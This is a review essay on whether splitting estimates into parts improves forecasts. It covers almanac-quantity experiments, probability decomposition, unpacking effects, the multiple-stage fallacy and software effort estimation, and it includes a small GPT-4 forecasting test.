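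MacGregor and Armstrong attribute the failures to parts that were too hard to estimate. For six of the problems, they compared how much people disagreed about each part with how much they disagreed about the target. By this measure, the parts were easier to estimate than the target for the coin, the presidents and wheat, but not for *TV Guide*, bank failures or Argentine immigrants, and decomposition increased the error on all three of the latter. On these six problems, having easier parts predicts success slightly better than having a large answer does. It explains why decomposition helped on the coin problem despite its tiny answer and hurt on *TV Guide* despite its large one.

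Decomposition failed most clearly on the immigration problem. It was meant to help people avoid extreme numbers, but here it started from the population of the United States, a nine-digit number, to estimate a four-digit one. The remaining parts have to reduce the population by a factor of about 90,000 to reach 2,800, so small mistakes about tiny shares can produce an enormous error.

MacGregor and Armstrong turned these findings into a procedure. The forecaster first rates how uncertain the target is and, if the question is important, measures how much people disagree about it. For uncertain targets, about 20 people make direct estimates. If the top quarter of their answers average seven digits or more, decomposition is worth considering. The forecaster then compares the spread of the direct answers with the spreads for the parts and the recomposed answer, and uses the direct method if its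 spread is smaller.

This procedure needs no true answers, so a forecaster could apply it to the size of the world economy in 2080. But it relies on agreement as a sign of accuracy, and that was misleading for two quantities in the experiment. Decomposition cut the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower quartile from 100 to 12 for athletic shoes and from 2,000 to 8 for wheat, but in both cases the whole middle half of the decomposed answers was above the true value.

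### Confidence and calibration

After answering, people gave the probability that their estimate was within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time and were right 10.9% of the time. Those who decomposed expected to be that close 32.6% of the time and were right 9.0% of the time. Overconfidence was therefore lower among those who decomposed, at 23.6 percentage points compared with 28.0.

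The improvement came entirely from lower confidence, since slightly fewer of the decomposed answers were within 10%. Lower confidence is reasonable when most answers are wrong by a factor of several. But a method that mainly lowers confidence is of little use to an overseer who wants a precise estimate.

People who received the decomposed problems also rated their knowledge lower before they had estimated anything. On the question about presidents, average confidence of being within 10% fell from 64.4% to 35.2%, although the answers were almost as good. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work made the problems seem harder, and that it might have been better to ask how difficult each part was, as Henrion, Fischer and Mullin did in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). Participants in that study said the parts were easier than the whole, but their estimates did not improve.

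### An experiment that found no gain

Henrion and colleagues asked participants to give five points on a probability distribution for each almanac quantity, including a median and values that they were 99% sure the truth would be above or below. One group estimated the quantity directly, another estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, and a third chose its own parts and how to combine them.

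Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or on calibration. This result is hard to reconcile with a 20-fold or even a 4-fold improvement, though it does not prove that the effect is zero. The researchers had given participants the population of the United States, the number that had caused trouble in the immigration problem, so ignorance of that figure cannot explain the result.

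The direction of the errors did change. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed estimates too high. The extremes of the distributions showed the same reversal. With direct estimates, the truth was often above a value that people had been 99% sure it would not exceed. With decomposed estimates, it was often below a value that they had been 99% sure it would not fall below. If people were well calibrated, each of these would happen 1% of the time.

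Hora, Dodd and Hora's *The use of decomposition in probability assessments of continuous variables*, also from 1993, reported a more favorable result: calibration was much better with decomposition on three quantities, including the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, decomposition was also more accurate on all three, each of which had a true value of at least eight digits. They count this as support for their own hypothesis. However, three quantities are very few, and if the errors on all three happened to be in the same direction, a method that shifted every answer the other way would look excellent.

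### Do people simply guess too low?

The reversal of bias suggests a simple explanation for the conflicting results. If direct guesses at huge numbers tend to be too low, any method that pushes answers up will look accurate on huge numbers, whether or not it helps people use what they know. The same method would make answers less accurate where direct guesses were already high enough.

MacGregor and Armstrong published the quartiles of the answers to their ten problems. The table shows the range of the middle half of the answers for the six large problems and for the problem about Argentine immigrants.

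| Quantity | True value | Direct answers | Decomposed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 3.5 million | 10,000 to 2.0 million | 2.5 to 5.8 million |
| *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 1.5 to 35 million | 0.9 to 63 million |
| Athletic shoes | 23.4 million | 1 to 100 million | 56 to 690 million |
| Car accidents | 24.1 million | 0.1 to 1.5 million | 1.2 to 63 million |
| Men's pants | 124 million | 1 to 100 million | 117 million to 3.4 billion |
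| Wheat | 4.2 billion | 15 million to 30 billion | 4.5 to 35 billion |
| Argentine immigrants | 2,800 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 550,000 |

The logarithmic midpoint of each range roughly indicates a typical answer. For direct estimates, this midpoint was below the truth on all six large problems, typically by a factor of about 9. Decomposition raised the midpoint on nine of the ten problems, though only trivially for *TV Guide*. On the Argentine immigrants problem, where direct answers were already too high, the increase made a moderate error much worse.

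Multiplying every direct answer on the six large problems by ten would do about as well as decomposition by this measure. The midpoints would be wrong by a typical factor of 2.9, compared with 3.1 for decomposition. Nobody could have known to use ten without seeing the correct answers. But since a constant can match decomposition, these six problems are weak evidence that decomposition helped people use their knowledge better.

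The 1988 data suggest the same thing. MacGregor and Armstrong calculated the error ratio of 99.3 from each group's average answer, not from individual answers. Averaging many people's answers cancels most of their random errors, so an error that large must come mainly from mistakes they shared. The ratio does not show whether the answers were too high or too low, but underestimation is more likely for such large numbers.

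Upward bias does not explain all the results, however. For the area of the United States, decomposition moved the typical answer almost exactly to the truth and reduced the spread from a factor of 200 to a factor of about 2. Multiplying the direct answers by ten would have left the spread unchanged. The results for bank failures do not fully fit this explanation either. Direct answers were mostly too low, and decomposition moved the typical answer closer to the truth, but the average error grew because many of the decomposed answers were far too high.

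These experiments suggest that decomposition can help by correcting a tendency to guess low and by letting people use parts they know well. Raising estimates of a long-run quantity helps only if unaided guesses about that quantity are too low, and people who underestimate today's wheat harvest may not underestimate economic growth over half a century.

### Who should choose the parts

In most of these comparisons, the researchers chose the parts, so people who decomposed their estimates had help from the researchers' knowledge. People who must choose the parts themselves could pick ones they know more about, or leave out something important.

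In a small exploratory comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, eleven people decomposed two problems on their own and eleven others received ready-made parts. Those who made their own parts did worse on both problems, but the differences were not significant, and with so few people only a very large difference would have been. Henrion and colleagues found no difference between the two approaches in accuracy or calibration, and people showed the same tendency to overestimate with both. However, ready-made parts had not improved on direct estimates in their experiment, so it could not show whether people lose the benefit of decomposition when they make their own parts. In the 1988 experiment, where structure did help, people who listed their own factors generally did worse than those who received the full algorithm.

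In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) tried to teach people to build algorithms for estimating quantities. They showed participants a wrong answer to an estimation question and asked whether it was too high or too low. After four such questions, participants received a tutorial on building an algorithm from facts they knew or could estimate, then wrote one for each of four more questions.

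Most people learned to write a usable algorithm, but this hardly improved their decisions. The share of correct answers rose from 65% to 69%, when guessing would give 50%. Lichtenstein and colleagues called the increase only marginally significant and "unimpressive in size". Everyone answered the untutored questions first, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The weak point was the facts people put in, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found that misinformation could seriously bias the result. Someone who is sure that the United States has 500 million people has no reason to check that figure, and will get answers that are far too high when using it in a logical algorithm for the number of schools, cars or dentists. A direct guess might have avoided the false fact.

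### Averaging several estimates

If direct answers run low and decomposed answers run high, averaging them should cancel some of the error. The ten problems from 1994 allow a rough test, using the same midpoints as before. The typical error was a factor of 5.2 for direct estimates and 2.9 for decomposed estimates. Averaging each problem's two midpoints on a logarithmic scale reduces it to 2.4. The average does best on problems such as wheat, where the two methods missed in opposite directions. On car accidents, where both were too low, it is worse than decomposition alone. Because these calculations use group midpoints, they do not show how well one person would do by averaging their own two estimates.

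The choice of average matters when estimates are this far apart. Suppose someone guesses directly that factories make 1 million pairs of pants a year and then arrives at 100 million by decomposition. The ordinary average is 50.5 million, about half the larger estimate, and the smaller one barely affects it. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 10 million, a factor of ten from each estimate.

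People seem to average without instruction. In a 1991 experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, MacGregor and Lichtenstein had people estimate the same quantity by different methods and then settle on a revised answer, which generally fell between the two estimates. This result doesn't show whether people give more weight to the better estimate. Someone who finds a mistake in one calculation should discard that calculation, because averaging would keep half of the error.

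MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends collecting several estimates where possible and sometimes decomposing the same question in several ways. Different decompositions help because two people who fill in the same worksheet will share any error in its design. For tobacco, one calculation could start from the number of smokers and another from farmland area and yield per acre. If the two answers differed by a factor of 20, the estimator would know that at least one part was badly wrong.

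The evidence for averaging forecasts in general is better than the evidence for averaging different decompositions. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, cite an analysis of 30 studies in which a combined forecast had 12% less error than its components had on average, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. The combined forecast was often more accurate than even its best component. The analysis covered many kinds of forecasts, not specifically direct and decomposed guesses at almanac quantities.

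### How much evidence there is

A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted at length in the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years on the value of decomposition. Only a few studies had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole directly. The review also cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or when people tire from making so many judgments.

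Studies since 2010 have tended to change the task instead of repeating these experiments. Tessier and Armstrong (2015) split economic data into a current level and a change, which is a different problem from guessing an unknown almanac figure. The 2026 study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues is closer because it uses quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, but it concerns groups that work through a problem together. *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law* found no gain in accuracy, which is another reason not to treat the early successes as settled.

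The 42% error reduction that summaries tend to repeat may also provide less independent evidence than it seems to. Green and colleagues report that MacGregor's 2001 review found this reduction from decomposition under high uncertainty, based on three studies and 15 tests. The 1975, 1988 and 1994 experiments also contain 15 problems with extreme and uncertain answers (three, six and six). If these are the same tests, the 42% summarizes experiments already described here, all by MacGregor, Armstrong or both, with various colleagues, and excludes the null result from Henrion and colleagues.

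## Laboratory experiments on estimating probabilities

Decomposition has less room to improve estimates of probabilities than estimates of large quantities. A guess at a large quantity can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but a probability must lie between 0 and 100%, and someone who knows nothing can always say 50%. Three experiments compared the accuracy of direct and decomposed probability estimates. Decomposition improved accuracy in one and made no general difference in the other two.

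### Three tests of accuracy

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, had 36 people forecast real events. Some forecasts were about one event and others about a compound, such as a fall in interest rates together with a rise in unemployment (an invented example). People judged the compounds directly, and they also judged the parts that give the same probability by formula:

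P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated than the holistic ones. They also had no better resolution, which is the ability to separate events that happened from those that did not. A forecaster who says 30% every morning in the town where it rains on 30% of days is well calibrated but has no resolution.

Another result from Wright and colleagues suggests a reason. They had expected people to forecast compound events differently from simple ones, but found very little difference. If people judge the whole about as well as a part, there is little to gain from splitting the estimate. They also found that coherence, or how well a person's probabilities fit together, was not closely related to accuracy. A worksheet can guarantee coherence by doing the multiplication, but the answer may still be wrong. The format of the question mattered more, since 29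 of the 36 people were better calibrated when they answered with probabilities than with odds.

Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, tested a different kind of split. Decision analysts often avoid asking how likely a cause is once its effect has appeared. They ask how likely the effect is with and without the cause, and then work backwards with Bayes' theorem:

P(cause, given effect) = P(effect, given cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(effect)

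Suppose 30% of students have a blue-eyed mother, and 60% of those students have blue eyes, compared with 10% of the other students. Then 18% of all students have both blue eyes and a blue-eyed mother, and 25% have blue eyes, so the chance that a blue-eyed student has a blue-eyed mother is 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72%. People could estimate that chance directly, or estimate the first three percentages and calculate it from them. The designers of early medical expert systems had the same choice, because they could ask doctors either how likely a disease is given the symptoms or how likely the symptoms are given the disease.

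Burns and Pearl asked 107 engineering undergraduates 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves to get true proportions for checking estimates. The questions formed 12 pairs of a supposed cause and its effect, such as taking typing in high school and being able to type at least 40 words a minute. Then 58 graduate students, who earned more for more accurate answers, estimated the proportions. For each pair, half of them judged three probabilities from cause to effect, and the other half judged three from effect to cause. Burns and Pearl could then compare one group's direct answer with an answer computed from the other group's three judgments.

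The 12 pairs, with four conditional probabilities each, gave 48 comparisons. Nine showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce two or three. The computed answers were more accurate in five of the nine and the direct answers in four. Burns and Pearl had believed that people reason more naturally from cause to effect, and were surprised to find so little sign of it. They concluded that breaking a judgment into parts does not always improve it.

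Burns and Pearl suggest that familiarity may matter. Someone who knows a subject well may judge the whole better than the parts, just as a pianist does better to think in scales and chords than in single muscle movements. The graduate students were judging the habits of people much like themselves. Burns and Pearl also describe a 1973 study by Gettys and colleagues in which people saw charts of students' heights, scores, sex and majors and judged the odds in their heads. They did almost as well as Bayes' theorem applied to the same charts. The formula was clearly better only in a second experiment, which used a version of the textbook problem about drawing from urns.

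The favorable result comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by conditional decomposition. For example, someone unsure whether Peru has more people than Chile might first judge how likely Lima is to be larger than Santiago, and then how likely Peru is to have more people if Lima is larger and if it is not. The students answered the questionnaire more than once, which showed how much their answers varied. The decomposed probabilities varied less and were more accurate on a quadratic score, a type that includes the Brier score.

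### Why only one of them found a gain

Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the gain to less random error and fewer answers that were too extreme. Both follow from the formula they used, conditional decomposition, which takes a weighted average of two conditional judgments. The answer must lie between those judgments, and some of their random error cancels, as it would in an average of two independent direct guesses.

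Making probability estimates less extreme can improve a score without adding any knowledge. Suppose a student says 95% on questions where she is right 75% of the time. Her average Brier score is 0.23. If the decomposition formula pulls every one of those answers down to 80%, her score improves to 0.19. A fair test would therefore compare decomposition with direct answers that have all been moved part of the way toward 50%.

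The compound forecasts in the 1988 study did not have this benefit, because multiplying two judgments does not average them. The average answers of Burns and Pearl's students were already slightly too moderate, with the true proportion closer to 0 or 100% in 65% of cases, so moderating them further would not have helped. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but the experiments also differed in subject matter and participants, and none of them tested this explanation.

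Moderation helps a forecaster who is overconfident but hurts one who is already too cautious. Researchers cannot check beforehand which she is when the forecast is for 30 years ahead.

### Naming more cases changes the answer

The three accuracy studies treat the choice of parts as neutral: the parts may be easy or hard to judge, but splitting does not itself push the answer in any direction. Other experiments show that it does. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, which they call its support and write as s. The judged probability of one possibility against another is its share of the total support:

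judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, the judged probability that a person who died last year in the United States died of natural causes is 6/10, or 60%. *Unpacking* natural causes by naming heart disease and cancer brings more evidence to mind. If this raises their support to 8, the probability becomes 67%. Unpacking unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and so on has the opposite effect. If their support rises from 4 to 6 while support for natural causes stays at 6, the probability of a natural death falls to 50%.

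In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death was due to heart disease at 22%, to cancer at 18% and to other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%. People who judged natural causes as a single category gave 58%. Both descriptions cover the same deaths, so the extra 15 points came from listing heart disease and cancer separately.

Unpacking can make people's estimates more or less accurate. About nine in ten American deaths are natural, so unpacking the natural causes moved the answer toward the truth, while unpacking the unnatural causes would have moved it away. The choice of which causes to list determines the direction of the error, and the person writing the list may not realize they are making that choice.

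When there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them tend to add up to 100%. When there are three or more and people judge each one separately against all the rest, the total tends to exceed 100%. The excess is smaller when people judge how many cases in a group fit each description, such as "how many of 100 deaths?", than when they judge the probability for a single case.

Omissions from lists also cause trouble. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to organize the ways a system can fail. The example was a car that fails to start, with branches for causes such as a weak battery, a faulty ignition or vandalism, and one for all other problems. The number of branches varied from four to eight. Participants, including experienced mechanics, imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches.

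If someone removes the branches for ignition, starting system and vandalism from the tree, the probability of "all other problems" should rise by the total probability of those branches. Even the mechanics raised it by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their training did worse. The piano-tuner calculation that forgets schools and concert halls has the same weakness, but the tree had a category for missing items and people still put too little in it.

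*Fault Trees* also reports that describing branches more fully had only small effects, but presenting one branch as two made that kind of failure seem more important. A person can therefore make a risk look larger by splitting it into two branches, or smaller by leaving it under "other".

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed an explanation for this. People who must divide 100% among a set of categories seem to start by giving each category an equal share, then adjust too little toward what they believe. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 20% chance that inflation will exceed 4%, and her answer falls halfway between that belief and the equal share. If her form has three ranges (below 2%, 2% to 4%, and above 4%), she starts at 33% for the top range and answers 27%. A colleague who has the same beliefs and also adjusts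 halfway gets a form that splits the top range into three. Three of his five ranges are above 4%, so he starts at a total of 60% for them, and his answers add up to 40%.

The same account fits the results for the car that fails to start. An equal split gives "all other problems" a starting share of 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. That increase is far too small if the missing branches covered half of all cases. Fox and Clemen compared their findings with this earlier work and argued that the usual explanations, such as people forgetting causes they cannot see, could not account for the whole effect.

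They also found that the pull toward equal shares was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, although it still affected leading experts in decision analysis. This is a concern for questions about the distant future, because a forecaster who divides the possible outcomes for 2080 into five scenarios may have little reason to prefer one to another. The probability assigned to each would then depend largely on the number of scenarios.

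The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem among professionals in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his long study of political forecasting. He asked experts to work through scenarios for the future of Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and of Japan. After they had divided the possible futures into more specific ones, their probabilities rose and added up to more than 100%, which cannot be right. The effect was larger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the study. Their willingness to take many possibilities seriously seems to have helped them with ordinary questions but made their estimates worse when they were given a long list of scenarios.

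### Chains of required steps

Critics of decomposition in forecasting often worry about the opposite error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the practice of listing many steps toward an outcome, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. He argued that adding enough steps can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

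The standard example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, from the "free-for-all" of the early campaign to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%, but the result is very sensitive to the number used for each stage.

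| Chance at each of six stages | Chance of the nomination |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Silver later decided that his figure had been too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post, quotes his view that 2% or 5% was a mistake but that 10% or 15% "would have been entirely appropriate". With six stages, an overall probability of 10% to 15% requires an average of 68% to 73% at each stage. Few readers would have objected to either 50% or 70% as a rough guess for one hurdle in an unusual campaign, but using 70% at all six stages gives an overall probability more than seven times as high as using 50%.

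Yudkowsky's first complaint is that each probability must assume that all the earlier stages have gone well. Imagine a candidate who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has an 80% chance of surviving any stage, and a weak one has 20%. Before the campaign starts, the chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ = 13%

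The two answers differ because surviving a stage is evidence that a candidate is strong. A candidate who has survived one stage has a 68% chance of surviving the second, and one who has survived four has an 80% chance of surviving the fifth. Someone who gives every stage a 50% chance is in effect assuming that we would learn nothing about Trump's appeal if he won Iowa, New Hampshire and the early primaries.

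By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. If he had a 50% chance of passing each of the other two, his overall chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A forecaster could get close to that figure by estimating about 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for the convention after that. According to the wiki article, even people who know the rule fail to apply it fully, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds much less than seeing one.

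Silver raised his estimate as the campaign went on. Hot Air's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) puts it at 12 or 13% in late January, just before voting began. Four stages then remained, starting with Iowa and New Hampshire, and a 50% chance of passing each would have given Trump only a 6% chance overall. Silver's new estimate corresponds to about 59% per stage, so he had become more optimistic about Trump's chances in the remaining stages, though much less so than the markets would be two months later.

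The second complaint is that some of the listed steps may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth never took place. Suppose that he had a 50% chance of winning a majority of delegates before the convention and, if he fell short, a 50% chance of winning at the convention. With the first four stages still at 50%, his chance of the nomination would have been 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or 4.7%, which is three times the estimate that requires him to pass all six stages.

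The third complaint is that estimates drift toward the middle of the scale. People hesitate to write 95% or 98% even for a step that hardly ever fails, and their cautious answers compound, as in the earlier example of a six-step project. A skeptic can also choose how many steps to list. Yudkowsky calls the method a "doomed methodology" and advises against using it at all.

Trump's nomination is weak evidence for that verdict, because it was a single event and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. It is also unclear whether the six stages produced the 2%, since Silver might have reached a similar number without listing them. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he attributed most of the problem to the lack of a statistical model behind his early forecasts, which he called "educated guesses". He also thought he had been overconfident and had overreacted to his earlier mistake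 of criticizing experts for dismissing Herman Cain, another outsider, shortly before Cain dropped out.

### Replies to the multiple-stage fallacy

The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs or a wrong list of steps. Two of the problems Yudkowsky raises can therefore be fixed by conditioning each step on the earlier ones and adding the routes that bypass a step. His critics can accept everything he says about Silver's forecast and still want to see the steps. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen at death. He called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman, writing as jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and agreed that people can misuse the method. But because Kaufman had published his numbers,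 Yudkowsky could say which steps he objected to.

Another reply is that unaided judgment has the opposite fault. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, which it cannot be. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky himself describes an experiment in which 68% of participants ranked it more likely that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. For someone who finds a plan convincing because every detail fits, writing down the steps and multiplying their probabilities is a reasonable corrective. But the experiment measured how many people ranked the two statements wrongly, not how far people overestimate the chance of a six-step chain, so we can't use it to determine whether listing the steps corrects the error or overcorrects it.

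Burns and Pearl found a slight tendency to choose probabilities that are too moderate, but in the general-knowledge experiments by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, the direct answers were too extreme. If six steps each have an 80% chance, the outcome has a 26% chance, but a forecaster who overconfidently gives each step 95% will arrive at 74%. Yudkowsky's warning applies to cautious forecasters and skeptics but is wrong for an enthusiastic project manager.

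### Predicting the direction of the error

Unpacking raises probability estimates and chaining lowers them, and a reluctance to use very small numbers can cause both. Suppose a machine has five parts, each with an independent 2% chance of failing within a year, and stops if any part fails. Its true chance of stopping is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. An engineer who is reluctant to use very small numbers gives each part a 5% chance of failing. If she is asked about ways the machine could fail, her estimates imply a 23% chance that it will stop, which is too high. If she is asked for the chance that each part keeps working, she says 95% for each, which implies a 77% chance that the machine will run all year, which is too low.

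These two estimates are the same mistake, since 23% and 77% add up to 100%. But readers will take one as alarmist about failure and the other as pessimistic about success, and may think the engineer has two biases. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the corresponding point about persuasion. Somebody can try to make an event look unlikely by listing many steps it requires, or likely by listing many ways it could happen.

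| Form of the split | Likely error when judgments of the parts drift to the middle |
|---|---|
| Alternative routes, any one of which is enough | Too high |
| Steps that must all succeed | Too low |
| Categories that must share 100% | Too high for whatever the form divides most finely |
| Weighted average over conditions | Too moderate |

A reviewer can use the table without knowing the answer, which makes it more useful for long-run forecasts than most findings in this field. If a report gives some outcome in 2080 a 1% chance based on eight required steps, the reviewer should look for steps whose probabilities are too low and for routes that the report left out. If it reaches 80% by adding up fifteen scenarios, she should suspect that many of them received a few points each just for being on the list. She can also ask the same forecaster to make the forecast in the other form. If the two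 forecasts don't match when they should, something is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Most real questions mix the forms. For example, an outcome may have three routes with four steps each. Cautious estimates for the steps lower the estimated probability of every route, while each added route raises the total. These errors may roughly cancel, but not reliably.

### Little direct evidence on multiplied forecasts

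Forecasters use chains of conditional probabilities for some consequential questions, including Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI. The blogger niplav (2024) looked for evidence that the method improves forecasts of yes-or-no events and found very little. The 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues cited successes, but on different tasks. In one, people extended a data series by separately estimating its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation. Those components add up to a quantity, so success with them is weak evidence that multiplying the probabilities of six political events would work. The arguments that chains produce probabilities that are too low are mostly conceptual, so there is little evidence on either side. Any positive results may also reflect extra effort, as a commenter pointed out on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an earlier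 version of niplav's review.

niplav then ran a small test on a language model, GPT-4 in its version of June 2023, and expected decomposition to lose. The model answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had resolved after the end of its training data. It answered once directly and once by listing necessary conditions and multiplying their conditional probabilities. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and is 0 for a perfect forecast, improved from −0.439 to −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, the model went from typically giving 64% to what actually happened to giving it 81%. niplav now believes that decomposition does push probabilities toward zero, but that it also makes the forecaster think more clearly, and that this matters more.

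The test cannot separate those two effects, because the decomposition prompt had the model write out its factors before answering, while the direct prompt allowed only a number, with no visible reasoning. niplav thought it slightly more likely than not that telling the model to think step by step would do better than decomposition. And if most of the events in the sample did not happen, a method that merely lowers every probability will score well, just as a method that raises every estimate looked good on very large almanac quantities.

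niplav proposed an experiment with human forecasters in which four people spend 20 minutes on each question and a random draw decides whether they decompose it. They could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. This design would control for time, but it could detect only a large effect. If the Brier scores of single forecasts typically differ from their average by 0.25, the difference between two groups of 35 has a standard error of 0.06. Decomposition would have to improve the score by about 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance. That is about half the difference between the score for always saying 50% and a perfect score.

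## Decomposition in business forecasts, project estimates and expert assessments

People who forecast at work often have records, such as last year's sales or the hours a similar project took. These records improve holistic estimates, leaving less for decomposition to improve than when students guess the size of the wheat harvest. Results for decomposition are mostly favorable with sales and similar data and mixed for software projects. Research on expert ratings supports the narrower claim that a formula combines the parts better than an expert does.

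### Extending a series of past figures

Suppose an ice-cream maker's long-run trend points to 1,200 tubs next July, and July sales usually run 30% above the trend. That gives a forecast of 1,560 tubs. If recent months have all been a little above the pattern, the forecaster may add another 20. Someone who extends the graph by eye has to judge all of this at once, and can easily mistake a hot summer for growth.

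Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, had people make these judgments one at a time with a graphical program called GRAFFECT. They modeled the trend and then the seasonal pattern, and the program removed each from the data before the next step. They then extrapolated from the remaining noise, and the program recombined the three parts. The resulting forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgment. They were also more accurate than exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data, a simple statistical method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

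The program did more than split the question, because removing the trend makes a seasonal pattern easier to see. To test splitting alone, Edmundson would have had to show the same cleaned-up data to people who then forecast in one step.

Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005), in *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, studied time series disturbed by several special events at once. People forecast more accurately when they estimated each event's effect separately than when they estimated the combined effect. The benefit was no greater when they had the most information to deal with, although it should have been if decomposition works by reducing mental overload.

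De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, found that people's sales forecasts for promotional periods were too low. Giving them a statistical forecast reduced the scatter in their answers but not this bias. Estimating the promotion's effect separately might help, although two promotions in the same week can raise sales by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

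Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Judgemental forecasting*, cited both time-series experiments as exceptions because few studies had included a control group making holistic forecasts. They wrote that many other proposals rested on "an act of faith" that decomposition improves accuracy, or on the fact that it leaves a record others can audit. The warnings about unfamiliar parts and fatigue in Goodwin and Wright (1993), *Improving judgmental time series forecasting*, apply readily to a business. A sales manager may know that she usually gets about 1,500 orders in July but have no idea what that figure would be with the trend removed. If she forecasts 500 products each month, making three judgments for each would require 1,500 judgments a month.

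Some of the largest reported gains come from splitting data before extrapolating it statistically. Road deaths, for example, tend to rise as people drive more and to fall as driving becomes safer, and a single trend line blends the two effects. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, split series by such opposing forces and made 800 forecasts, up to ten periods ahead. Error fell by more than half on the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for using the method, and hardly changed on the three that did not. These results support splitting a series when its parts have long records of their own, but the study did not test how well people can judge the parts.

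### Software projects, whole or task by task

Software developers can estimate a project's hours top-down, as a whole, or bottom-up, by adding up estimates for each task. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to estimate their own work both ways. Decomposition improved accuracy in one of two experiments. It did not reduce overconfidence. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% at either end of the students' ranges, where about 2% should have fallen. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did reduce overconfidence.

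Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* gives the most detailed comparison. Jørgensen paid a large consultancy to provide seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. The teams read the specifications of two real projects, which had taken other employees 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project bottom-up and the other top-down, with one group of teams starting bottom-up and the other starting top-down.

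| Team | Bottom-up error | Top-down error | Similar past projects recalled for the top-down estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 75% | None |
| 2 | 21% | 25% | None |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | Two |
| 4 | 12% | 109% | One, but not its hours |
| 5 | 52% | 64% | None |
| 6 | 1% | 60% | One, but not its hours |
| 7 | 40% | 12% | Three |
| Average | 26% | 51% | |

Five of the seven teams did better when they estimated bottom-up. If the methods were equally good, five or more teams would do better that way nearly a quarter of the time by chance, so the count alone is weak evidence. The two exceptions, teams 3 and 7, were the only ones that could remember similar projects and how long they had taken. Jørgensen concluded that companies should estimate bottom-up unless the estimators have experience of very similar projects or access to records of them.

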